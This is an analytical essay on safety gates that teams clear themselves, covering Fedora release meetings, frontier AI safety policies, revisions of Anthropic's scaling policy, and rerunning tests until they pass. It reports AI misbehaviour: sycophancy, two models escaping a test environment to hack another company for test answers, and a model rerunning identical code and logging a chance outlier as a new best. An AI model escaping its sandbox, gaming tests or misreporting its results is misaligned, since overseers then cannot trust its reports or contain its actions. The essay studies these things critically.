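# Safety gates that the gated team can clear itself, and how they erode

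## What a self-cleared safety gate is and how it works

A safety gate is a point in a process where work must stop until someone judges that a stated condition holds. Nuclear operators, car makers, software projects and AI companies all rely on such gates. A gate is self-cleared when the people who want to proceed can make that judgement themselves, or when whoever makes it answers to them or shares their goal. The arrangement is common and has advantages, but it lets the party with the most to gain from a pass decide what counts as one. Such a gate can erode, meaning that it gradually loses its power to stop work while the procedure continues.

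### One release decision, part by part

On 23 April 2026, contributors to Fedora Linux, a free operating system sponsored by the software company Red Hat, met online to decide whether version 44 could ship. The minutes, *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting #2* (2026), are a useful example because few organisations publish minutes of such meetings.

The standard is the written condition that must hold before work proceeds. Fedora's standard is a list of release criteria, and a bug that violates one of them is a "blocker". One criterion excludes known security bugs of "important" or higher severity that a later update cannot satisfactorily resolve. Version 150 of the Firefox browser had just fixed 271 security issues of unstated severity, and nobody at the meeting knew whether any were "important" or worse. The group chose to assume that at least one was, which ruled out any build with the older browser.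 Written standards often need this kind of interpretation. The strict reading was easy to adopt here because a build with the new browser already existed.

The evidence consisted of test results. Coverage was close to complete, but nobody had tested installing Fedora beside Windows 11, and nobody had run the advanced storage tests because Red Hat had lost an employee. As of 2024, Fedora's *Go No Go Meeting* page said that the quality team may not approve a release while validation testing is incomplete, and that there is "no room for discretion", but the group used discretion and called the coverage acceptable.

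The sign-off comes next. It is the recorded decision by a named person or body that the standard is met. Fedora's procedure calls for unanimity among representatives of development, release engineering and quality assurance. The minutes of Fedora's *F43 Final Go/No-Go meeting* (2025) show that the chair polled the engineering steering committee, release engineering and quality assurance in turn. Six months later, at the meeting for version 44, nobody from release engineering attended because of leave and time zones. The chair, who had already led the blocker review for the quality team, recorded that he and another participant "play releng on TV and we say it's fine", and the release was "GO" within a minute.

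Two blockers were still open less than half an hour before the sign-off. The group waived them, which means it gave permission to proceed although the standard was not met. Fedora's published rules for waivers have two steps. The groups must first agree that the bug violates the criteria, and only then may they decide separately to postpone the fix to a later release. They may postpone fixes for bugs that someone proposed as blockers five days or fewer before the meeting, and for bugs that are impractical to fix in reasonable time. They may weigh factors such as the severity of the bug, the number of users it will affect and whether the total delay has become unacceptable. One of the two bugs let users create boot partitions that were too small. The group accepted it as a blocker and waived it 26 minutes later. The other depended on outside developers who could not promise a fix in time.

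The last part of a gate is what happens on failure. Version 44 had failed on 16 April. According to Fedora's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting* (2026), it had four accepted blockers, nobody proposed to waive all four, and the release slipped by a week, as the procedure prescribes. On 23 April the group waived one of those blockers, a bug that nobody had repaired, so it no longer stopped the release. Under the rules, a refusal lasts a week before the question reopens, whereas an approval is final and no later test result can reverse it.

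### Three settings

In software release, the gate stands between a finished build and its users. Commercial gates have much the same parts as Fedora's but are usually kept out of public view. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT. Each update went through automated tests, hands-on sessions with internal experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small share of users. Only some of these checks could block a launch. The blocking safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while tests for faults such as hallucination and deception were used more to track progress.

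Safety engineering adds an explicit argument that the evidence meets the standard, which Fedora's gate hardly needs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and lists car making, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have since adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposes the method for the most capable AI models, divides a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the conclusion holds. The developer normally writes the case, and at an AI company the developer may also accept it.

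The newest setting is the frontier safety policy, an AI company's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that helped to originate the idea, counted twelve such policies in December 2025. Most of them rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, for example, places a model at the "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. In each case the company applies the conditions to itself,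 though California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

### Degrees of independence

Whether a gate is self-cleared is partly a matter of degree. One can rank the possible judges by their distance from the work:

1. the author of the work;
2. a colleague on the same team;
3. another team under the same manager;
4. an internal body with its own reporting line, for instance to the board;
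5. an outsider whom the developer pays;
6. a regulator with legal power to refuse.

A gate that an author, a teammate or a neighbouring team clears is self-cleared under any definition. An internal body with its own reporting line is harder to classify, because its members do not answer to the manager who wants the release but are paid by the same company. A paid outsider can also come to share the client's goal if the next contract depends on a pass. Fedora's three groups do different work and must agree unanimously, so none can outvote another, but they all belong to the project that is trying to ship the release. When one person chairs the meeting, speaks for quality and stands in for release engineering, the gate becomes somewhat less independent even though the rules have not changed.

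Some industries set the required degree of independence in advance. For car electronics, the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, describes compliance with the safety standard ISO 26262 as resting on an accepted safety case and, for the more hazardous functions, on an assessment whose independence rises with the level of risk. AI companies have no such settled standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The scores cover only published policies, and a company may do more than it writes down. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it would let the US government review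 its models before release under a voluntary executive order, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. Because the company consents to it, this kind of review is less independent than a regulator's, though more independent than a paid outsider's.

### The case for letting the team decide

Firms have legitimate reasons to let a team clear its own safety gate. The most important is that the people who built a system know where it is fragile and which tests mean little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that argues for outside audits of AI companies, acknowledges that outside assessors may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they need to assess risk.

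Outside reviewers are also slow and expensive. The same paper proposes four levels of assurance, and cost and time rise with each level as auditors verify more for themselves. Fedora's volunteers settled three proposed blockers, two waivers and a release in under an hour and a half. An outside reviewer would have needed longer than that just to learn the system. Self-clearing is also flexible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists as a benefit that developers can choose methods that suit a particular system, which matters when systems change faster than anyone can write rules for them.

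Another argument for letting a team clear its own gate is ownership. A team that will have to repair and explain a failure has reason to look for faults beforehand, but it may leave that work to an inspector if it expects one. The argument is sound for harms that affect the team, but their share of the total harm varies greatly from one product to another.

### The incentive to proceed

A small model makes the difficulty precise. Let *p* be the chance of failure as the decider judges it, *H* the harm that the decider will bear if the failure happens, and *D* the cost of delay to the decider. Going ahead has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and stopping costs *D*. A decider who wants the lower cost therefore stops when

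*p* × *H* > *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / *H*.

Suppose that a delay would cost the team 10 million dollars and a failure would cost it 100 million. The team stops if it thinks the chance of failure is above 10 percent. But if the total harm from a failure, including harm to users and bystanders, is 2 billion dollars, the team should stop at any chance above 0.5 percent. Between 0.5 and 10 percent, it goes ahead when it should stop, even if it is honest and calculates correctly. At 5 percent, the team proceeds because its own expected loss is 5 million dollars, less than the 10 million a delay would cost, although the expected loss to everyone, including the team, is 100 million.

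The model omits some factors that weaken the case for stopping. Delay can also hurt outsiders. If users would lose a further 30 million by waiting, the full cost of delay is 40 million, and stopping is warranted only if the chance of failure is above 2 percent. The model also assumes that the delay removes the danger. If it only halves the chance of failure, the delay is worth half as much and both thresholds double, to 20 percent for the team and 1 percent for everyone (leaving aside the users' loss). A wide gap between the thresholds remains in all these variants, mainly because the team bears only part of the harm it causes.

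An estimate of *p* that is too low widens the gap. If the team's estimate is half the true figure, a team that means to stop above 10 percent stops only when the true chance exceeds 20 percent. If the estimate is a tenth of the true figure, even certain failure looks like a 10 percent chance, which does not exceed the threshold, so the team never stops. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date, and a narrow enough scope will produce a low *p* even if the team reports its estimate honestly.

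OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how such an estimate can arise. In April 2025 the update generally did well in automated tests, and the users in the trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that trial users were more likely to come back daily to the new version, and that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had objected to it. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. It is easy to see how someone weighing good test numbers against testers' impressions would arrive at a low *p*.

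Several things narrow the gap by raising *H*, including damage to a company's reputation and legal liability. The GPT-4o launch embarrassed OpenAI within a weekend, and Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies respond to public assessment, especially when their standing affects recruitment or relations with regulators. By November 2025 OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT. The suits concern the chatbot's conduct more broadly than that one update, and such claims can be large. A fine under California's law, by contrast, is at most 1 million dollars for each violation of a company's own framework. If *H* is 100 million dollars, adding one such fine would lower the team's threshold only from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

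Sincere concern works differently because it makes the decider count harm that will never appear in the accounts. In the example, a team that gives other people's losses a tenth of the weight of its own would behave as if *H* were 290 million and stop at about 3.4 percent. Such concern may partly explain a decision at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Its chief executive announced in November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Judging from Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, no outside body forced the pause. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a team is acting out of concern or to protect its long-term reputation, but the model works the same way in either case.

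### Gates that constrain and ritual gates

A ritual gate is one that people still go through although it no longer changes what happens. A gate still constrains a team if some realistic result would change the decision. Realistic results are the kinds of bad results that such tests do sometimes produce. A build that fails to start is not a useful example, because almost any team would halt for that.

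By this measure, Fedora's gate does constrain releases, whether or not it is self-cleared. Version 43 failed on 16 October 2025 because of unresolved blockers and incomplete testing, then passed a week later (Linuxiac, *Fedora 43 Final Build Approved, Official Release Set for October 28*, 2025). Version 44 failed once. Version 45 missed two release dates in October 2026, the second because of outstanding blockers (Linuxiac, *Fedora Linux 45 Delayed Again, New Release Date Set for November 3*, 2026). Under the incentive model, one reason the gate holds may be that failing it delays the release by a week, so *D* is small. A company that would lose its lead over a rival in that week would probably be less firm.

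One part of a gate can also be a formality while another has real force. At OpenAI in April 2025, safety evaluations could block a launch, but the one time experts' hands-on testing conflicted with the user trial, it did not change the decision. OpenAI later said the launch was a mistake and committed to blocking future launches over a model's behaviour, on qualitative signals if necessary, even when user metrics look good. Fedora's vacant release engineering seat raises a similar doubt about one part of a gate that otherwise works, because the stand-ins had already agreed to everything that came before.

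A team that knows its gate is strict may fix every serious fault before the meeting and pass each time. Its record will then look the same as that of a team whose gate would let anything through, so counting refusals is not enough to tell whether a gate is strict.

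## How standards are read to fit or rewritten

A team can follow every step of its gate and still get past a standard, either by interpreting the standard so that its product meets it or by rewriting the standard. The tests still run, the meeting takes place and someone signs, so an outsider sees a working procedure. Neither interpreting nor rewriting a standard is improper in itself. The Fedora group had to interpret an unclear rule about security bugs and chose the strict reading, and a standard written years before the technology it governs will probably contain mistakes that need correcting. But when a team clears its own gate, the team that interprets or revises the standard also benefits if the product passes.

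### Three disputed readings

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its frontier safety policy. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, a High rating is supposed to trigger tighter security, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, help for cyber defenders, and protection against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour by the model when OpenAI uses it heavily for internal research. The dispute was about the last of these, the misalignment safeguards.

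OpenAI states early in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the High rating activates "the associated safeguards". In a note much later in the document, it reports having "recently realized" that the policy's wording is ambiguous and could suggest that every model rated High in cybersecurity needs misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI says it meant to require them only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had no evidence that this model had that ability.

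The Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies follow their own policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its policy required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the group's case and adds that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the clause unambiguous.

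OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose, because a model with bad aims can do more damage if it can pursue them for days without help. The company disclosed the reading on the day of the launch, but only once a model had met the literal trigger. It also had no robust test for the condition it added, and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If nobody can test a condition properly, a company can keep finding it unmet. The same system card records that US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, which is relevant to long-range autonomy but does not prove it.

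OpenAI also applied the burden of proof inconsistently within the document, and was cautious where it already had safeguards in place. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, and its safeguards against misuse were ready. It treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence to the contrary. Its monitoring of internal use reviewed activity after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

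An incident in July 2026 made OpenAI's reading harder to defend. Two of its models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. They reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to satisfy the autonomy condition. Several experts told Nolan that the models might also have reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI has promised to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but saw room for another dispute, because the definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer questions about the rating but promised a technical report after a review.

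Google's dispute was over what counts as a new model. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its policy to run evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini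 3.1 Pro all along.

Even if that suspicion is wrong, Google's first answer does not fit the rule as quoted. The update's performance triggers the rule, whatever the underlying model, and a rise from 31.1 to 84.6 percent is hard to call immaterial. Skill at abstract puzzles may reveal little about, say, help with weapons, but a company would find that out by running the evaluations. If Google did run them, it may well have complied, because the quoted clause concerns evaluation and not publication, but outsiders had only Google's word that it had.

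xAI's rule contained a number, which ought to leave less room for interpretation. Under the policy it published in August 2025, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. No reading of that result could bring it under the limit, so xAI turned to the scope of the rule and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models do. The exemption would have been more convincing if xAI had written it into the policy a week earlier, together with a different limit for coding models.

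A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but also places it just below the threshold, which is a ceiling on lying. Both descriptions can't be right, because a model that was honest 49 percent of the time and lied otherwise would be at 51 percent, over the limit. The figure is therefore almost certainly the share of lies, and the model passed by one point. On a test of 1,000 questions, a result of 49 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points (the square root of 0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000), so a model whose true rate was slightly over the limit could easily score 49. The limit itself is the more serious weakness, because a model can meet it while lying in almost half of its answers.

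Gallagher points out that no independent body settles such disputes before a model ships. Each company's reading took effect immediately, and critics could object only after people were already using the product.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

When a standard's wording can't be read to fit, a company can rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best documented case, since the company has revised it eight times and keeps a public change log. The first version, published in September 2023, tied levels of model ability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model reached a level of ability before the matching safeguards were in place.

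The table is based on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and, for version 3.0, on Williams and Freund's analysis in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. It omits version 3.3 (May 2026) because it is unclear from the log whether that version's new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is easier or harder to reach.

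| Version | Looser | Stricter or clearer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; general requirements in place of fixed test methods; an autonomy threshold that no longer triggers safeguards automatically | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
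| 2.2, May 2025 | A security standard that covers fewer insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause; the most demanding safeguards become recommendations to the industry | Regular risk reports that also cover internal models; a public roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | An unclear research threshold now has the meaning that is harder to reach | An explicit statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
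| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, can request outside review |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The research threshold does not count as crossed while overall progress is steady or slowing; full reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff | A duty to disclose redactions |

Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2024, after a year in which it had missed some of its own requirements. It published a list of four shortfalls and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. In two cases, it changed the standard to match its existing practice. One round of tests had finished three days after a three-month deadline, and the new policy set the interval at six months. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish a promised safety margin, which covered a sixfold increase in scale, and the new policy substituted informal estimates. Anthropic's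 reasons for both changes were credible. Quarterly deadlines had favoured frequent tests over good ones, and nobody knew how to calculate the margin with confidence.

The May 2025 revision changed a single footnote. Before that, the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came mainly from many users getting around a model's safeguards, so the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk.

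That may be right, but the timing gives reason for doubt, because Anthropic first put its ASL-3 protections into force in the same month. Holden Karnofsky helped devise such policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls that some colleagues thought the security standard was meant to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access, which he considers an unrealistic goal for the time they had. On that reading of the earlier text, Anthropic would probably have failed its own gate.

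Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had mitigated the risk of misaligned behaviour. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the commitment to write the case.

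Version 3.0 also removed the commitment to pause. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now one of the recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic gave up promises about future safeguards, but Williams and Freund stress that it lowered none of those it already had.

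A separate document for California law made that change easier. Gallagher recounts that just before Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of submitting the Responsible Scaling Policy. She describes the framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic explains in a footnote to the main policy that laws define terms such as "catastrophic risk" in particular ways, which it prefers to address separately. Separating the documents is reasonable, but it leaves the detailed promises voluntary, so Anthropic can revise them without changing the vaguer text that the law obliges it to follow.

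### When a rival's conduct changes the standard

Some policies state when they can be relaxed. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund show that the second version allowed this in a much more ordinary situation. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures.

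Before version 3.0, Anthropic began from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now begins from weaker commitments and adds to them in certain situations. It will delay development if it is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are worse. Neither condition holds in a close race with one careless rival. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so.

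OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This makes sense for a single company, since withholding a model prevents little harm once a similar one is available. But when several companies adopt such clauses, one careless release gives another company a reason to relax its requirements, and that company's own release then gives the others the same reason. Even if every company acts honestly, the whole industry will drift towards the standard of its least careful member. Each company also judges for itself what its rivals have done, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure.

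### Karnofsky's defence of version 3.0

Karnofsky had argued for the change since February 2025 and considers the new policy an improvement, mainly because of how the old one affected the people assessing risk. If they found that a model had crossed either of two high thresholds, one for weapons and one for automated research, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which he thinks could have been extremely damaging to the company with little benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure.

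It was so strong because the required safeguards were out of reach. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then except to halt development, perhaps for years, or to slow it almost as much. When he and others wrote the old goals, they had asked what would make the risk low, without requiring that the goals be achievable.

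Karnofsky argues that goals of that kind distort work as well as assessment. Staff could attempt long shots that would probably waste resources, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not come due soon. People who find a safeguard unreasonable tend to follow its wording but neglect its purpose, and they may turn against safety measures in general. He proposes setting goals that are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's roadmap is meant to contain such goals, with embarrassment and poor performance reviews as the penalty for missing them.

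He also expects reports to be more honest once the self-imposed penalties are gone. A safety case presumes that the company has met a particular standard, whereas a risk report only has to describe the current level of risk, whatever it is. Under the old policy, the people writing the report would constantly have had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that the safeguards were sufficient, because the alternative was a pause.

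Some defenders of the old rule hoped that a pause would at least warn others of the danger. Karnofsky doubts it, because a company can lose the ability to show that risk is low before it can persuade others that risk is high, a gap he calls the grey zone. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused alone at such a time would look alarmist and that some rivals would see an opportunity. He accepts that a unilateral pause could one day be right but has little confidence that anyone can define the circumstances beforehand.

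Anthropic could have kept the old text and invoked its exception for rivals when needed. Karnofsky also leans against that option, because staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from and other developers would have learned that a company can scrap such commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. He thinks revising the text early and arguing for the change openly sends a better message.

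### Whether the old rule ever bound

Critics can object that a rule never bound its author if the author revises it once it starts to bind. One commenter on Karnofsky's post reported hearing from Anthropic employees, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy bound the company, and called the change a meaningful breach of promise. The commenter had also warned employees that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable, and says nearly all of them dismissed the warning. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions.

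Karnofsky concedes most of this about the pause. He does not believe any frontier company will slow down significantly because of such a policy, and he says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He points out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and he holds the company responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But it is too strong to say that the policy as a whole never bound Anthropic, since Karnofsky credits it with protections the company would not otherwise have built.

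The argument about honest assessment is harder to dismiss, because it follows from the incentive model in the previous section. A pause of several years makes *D*, the cost of delay, very large. If *D* exceeds *H*, the harm that the company itself would bear from a failure, even certain failure would not make stopping worthwhile for the company. A company that both bears the cost of delay and judges the evidence will be tempted to find that the rule does not apply. Removing the required pause would remove that temptation, but an honest finding would then achieve much less.

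A milder rule can make assessors more honest without reducing the average risk. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Under a strict rule, a finding that it has done so triggers a response that removes all the risk, but assessors are under so much pressure that they reach this finding only one time in five. The strict rule therefore removes 20 percent of the risk on average. Under a mild rule, assessors reach the finding four times in five, but the response removes only a quarter of the risk, so the average reduction is again 20 percent.

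Karnofsky's case thus depends on how badly the old rule distorted findings and on how much the company now does in response to a finding. If the pressure had not yet produced unreasonable calls, as he believes, the revision did little at the time to make findings more honest. His stronger point is that the pressure would have grown as models approached the thresholds. Removing the penalty was one remedy, but Anthropic could instead have kept it and let someone who would not be hurt by a pause judge the evidence. Version 3.0 does this only to a small extent, since it requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and contains significant redactions.

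Some evidence on honesty emerged in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic amended its prospectus for investors to state that it had met its automated research threshold. The threshold is met when AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and the automation of research is plausibly one of the reasons. Anthropic based the finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. Karnofsky thought a finding of dramatic acceleration would force a pause under the old policy. Under the new one, Anthropic's plans at that point include recording and monitoring its internal AI development, ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. The announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will admit more when the admission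 has milder consequences.

Other details fit less well. A company has legal reasons to give investors an accurate prospectus whatever its safety policy, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In August, with no automatic pause at stake, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The outside evaluator METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. METR also thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had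 not yet been crossed. People can honestly disagree about a result so close to the threshold, but pressure can also more easily influence their judgement when the result is that close, and a company may have reasons to report a low figure even when no pause would follow.

### Telling a correction from a weakening

A company can give plausible reasons for both a sound correction and a convenient weakening, so the reasons alone don't distinguish them. Applying the old and new text to the same model is more informative. If the result is the same, the revision has at least not cleared a model that the old rule would have stopped. If the model fails the old text and passes the new one, the company has used the revision to get through its own gate and should give a much stronger justification. By this measure, a test that is three days late hardly matters, but the security change of May 2025 probably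 does. Publishing an assessment against both versions of the footnote would show whether it does.

A reason also carries more weight if someone recorded it before knowing which result it would favour. OpenAI's reading of its policy would be strongly supported if drafts or messages from the time of writing showed that the company already had long-range autonomy in mind. An earlier xAI document exempting coding models would do the same for xAI's treatment of Grok Code Fast 1. Karnofsky's year of internal argument counts in his favour, but it would count for more if Anthropic's leaders had not already expected the thresholds to come within reach soon. Anthropic's latest change to the research threshold took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date by which METR thought a crossing plausible. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic AI self-improvement and had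 proved hard to define. Its calculations under the earlier wording would show whether the change affected the result.

Honest mistakes should also make a rule too strict in some places and too lax in others. In Anthropic's change log, most of the tightening applies to reports and reviews, while most of the loosening applies to conditions that could stop work. The thresholds added in 2024 and 2025 are exceptions, but under version 3.0 they can no longer force a halt. Gradual weakening would produce this pattern, but so would correcting a first draft that was far too strict, which is roughly how Karnofsky sees it. A revision that tightened a condition the company was close to failing would be better evidence of good faith, but no entry up to July 2026 clearly does that. Anthropic deserves some credit for the November 2026 finding, because it chose to count acceleration that it only expected.

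Outsiders can also ask whether the replacement serves the same purpose as what it replaced. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0, then warmed to it because the risk reports cover internal models and explain decisions to proceed, although Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Outsiders can at least check the roadmap for changes, because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set itself the goal of becoming, by the following January, at least as good at finding ways round its own safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It recorded that goal as complete in October. If the archive fills up with goals that Anthropic softened after missing them, the company will in effect have defined "ambitious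 but achievable" as whatever it managed to do.

The best evidence of whether a company sincerely holds a disputed reading of its own standard is whether it keeps that reading once it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026, OpenAI's narrow reading of its misalignment clause excused a model from safeguards that were not ready. The same reading appears to require those safeguards for models that can hack other companies and work alone for days. The February reading was probably sincere if OpenAI applies it to those models, but the critics were probably right if OpenAI adds a further condition.

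## Tests and surveys run by the team that needs a pass

A team can influence the result without changing the standard, because it usually produces the evidence as well. It picks the test, decides how hard to push the system, chooses when to stop and interprets the answers. Each of these decisions can have a sound technical reason and still be enough to make a product pass.

### Running a test until it passes

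Many test results vary by chance. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and a program's running time fluctuates even when nobody changes the code. Suppose a system that should fail a test has a 20 percent chance of passing any given run. The chance that it fails five independent runs in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so it has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once. Over ten runs, that chance rises to 89 percent. A team that reruns every failed test and keeps the first pass will therefore clear most such systems without falsifying any results.

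A rule that counts every run gives a very different outcome. If the system must pass at least four runs out of five, its chance of getting through is

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0067,

or less than 1 percent. A good system that passes 95 percent of single runs would still get through 98 percent of the time. The rule beats a single run both at stopping bad systems and at passing good ones, provided that the team fixes the number of runs in advance and reports them all. Demanding five passes out of five would be stricter still, but it would turn the good system away almost a quarter of the time.

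A product close to the limit needs very little luck to pass. Grok 4.1 Thinking passed xAI's 50 percent limit on lying by one point. A model whose true rate of lying was 51 percent would score 50 percent or less on about a quarter of 1,000-question tests. If the team ran five such tests, each with new questions, the model would have a nearly 80 percent chance of passing at least one. xAI may not have repeated its test, but readers can't tell from a single published score whether a company did.

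An AI model can do the same. The Claude Mythos Preview system card describes a session in which a user asked the model to make a program faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code under names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as "NEW BEST". That outlier was about two standard deviations below the norm. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, unchanged code should produce a time that low about once in 44 runs, so chance alone would produce three or four in 160 runs.

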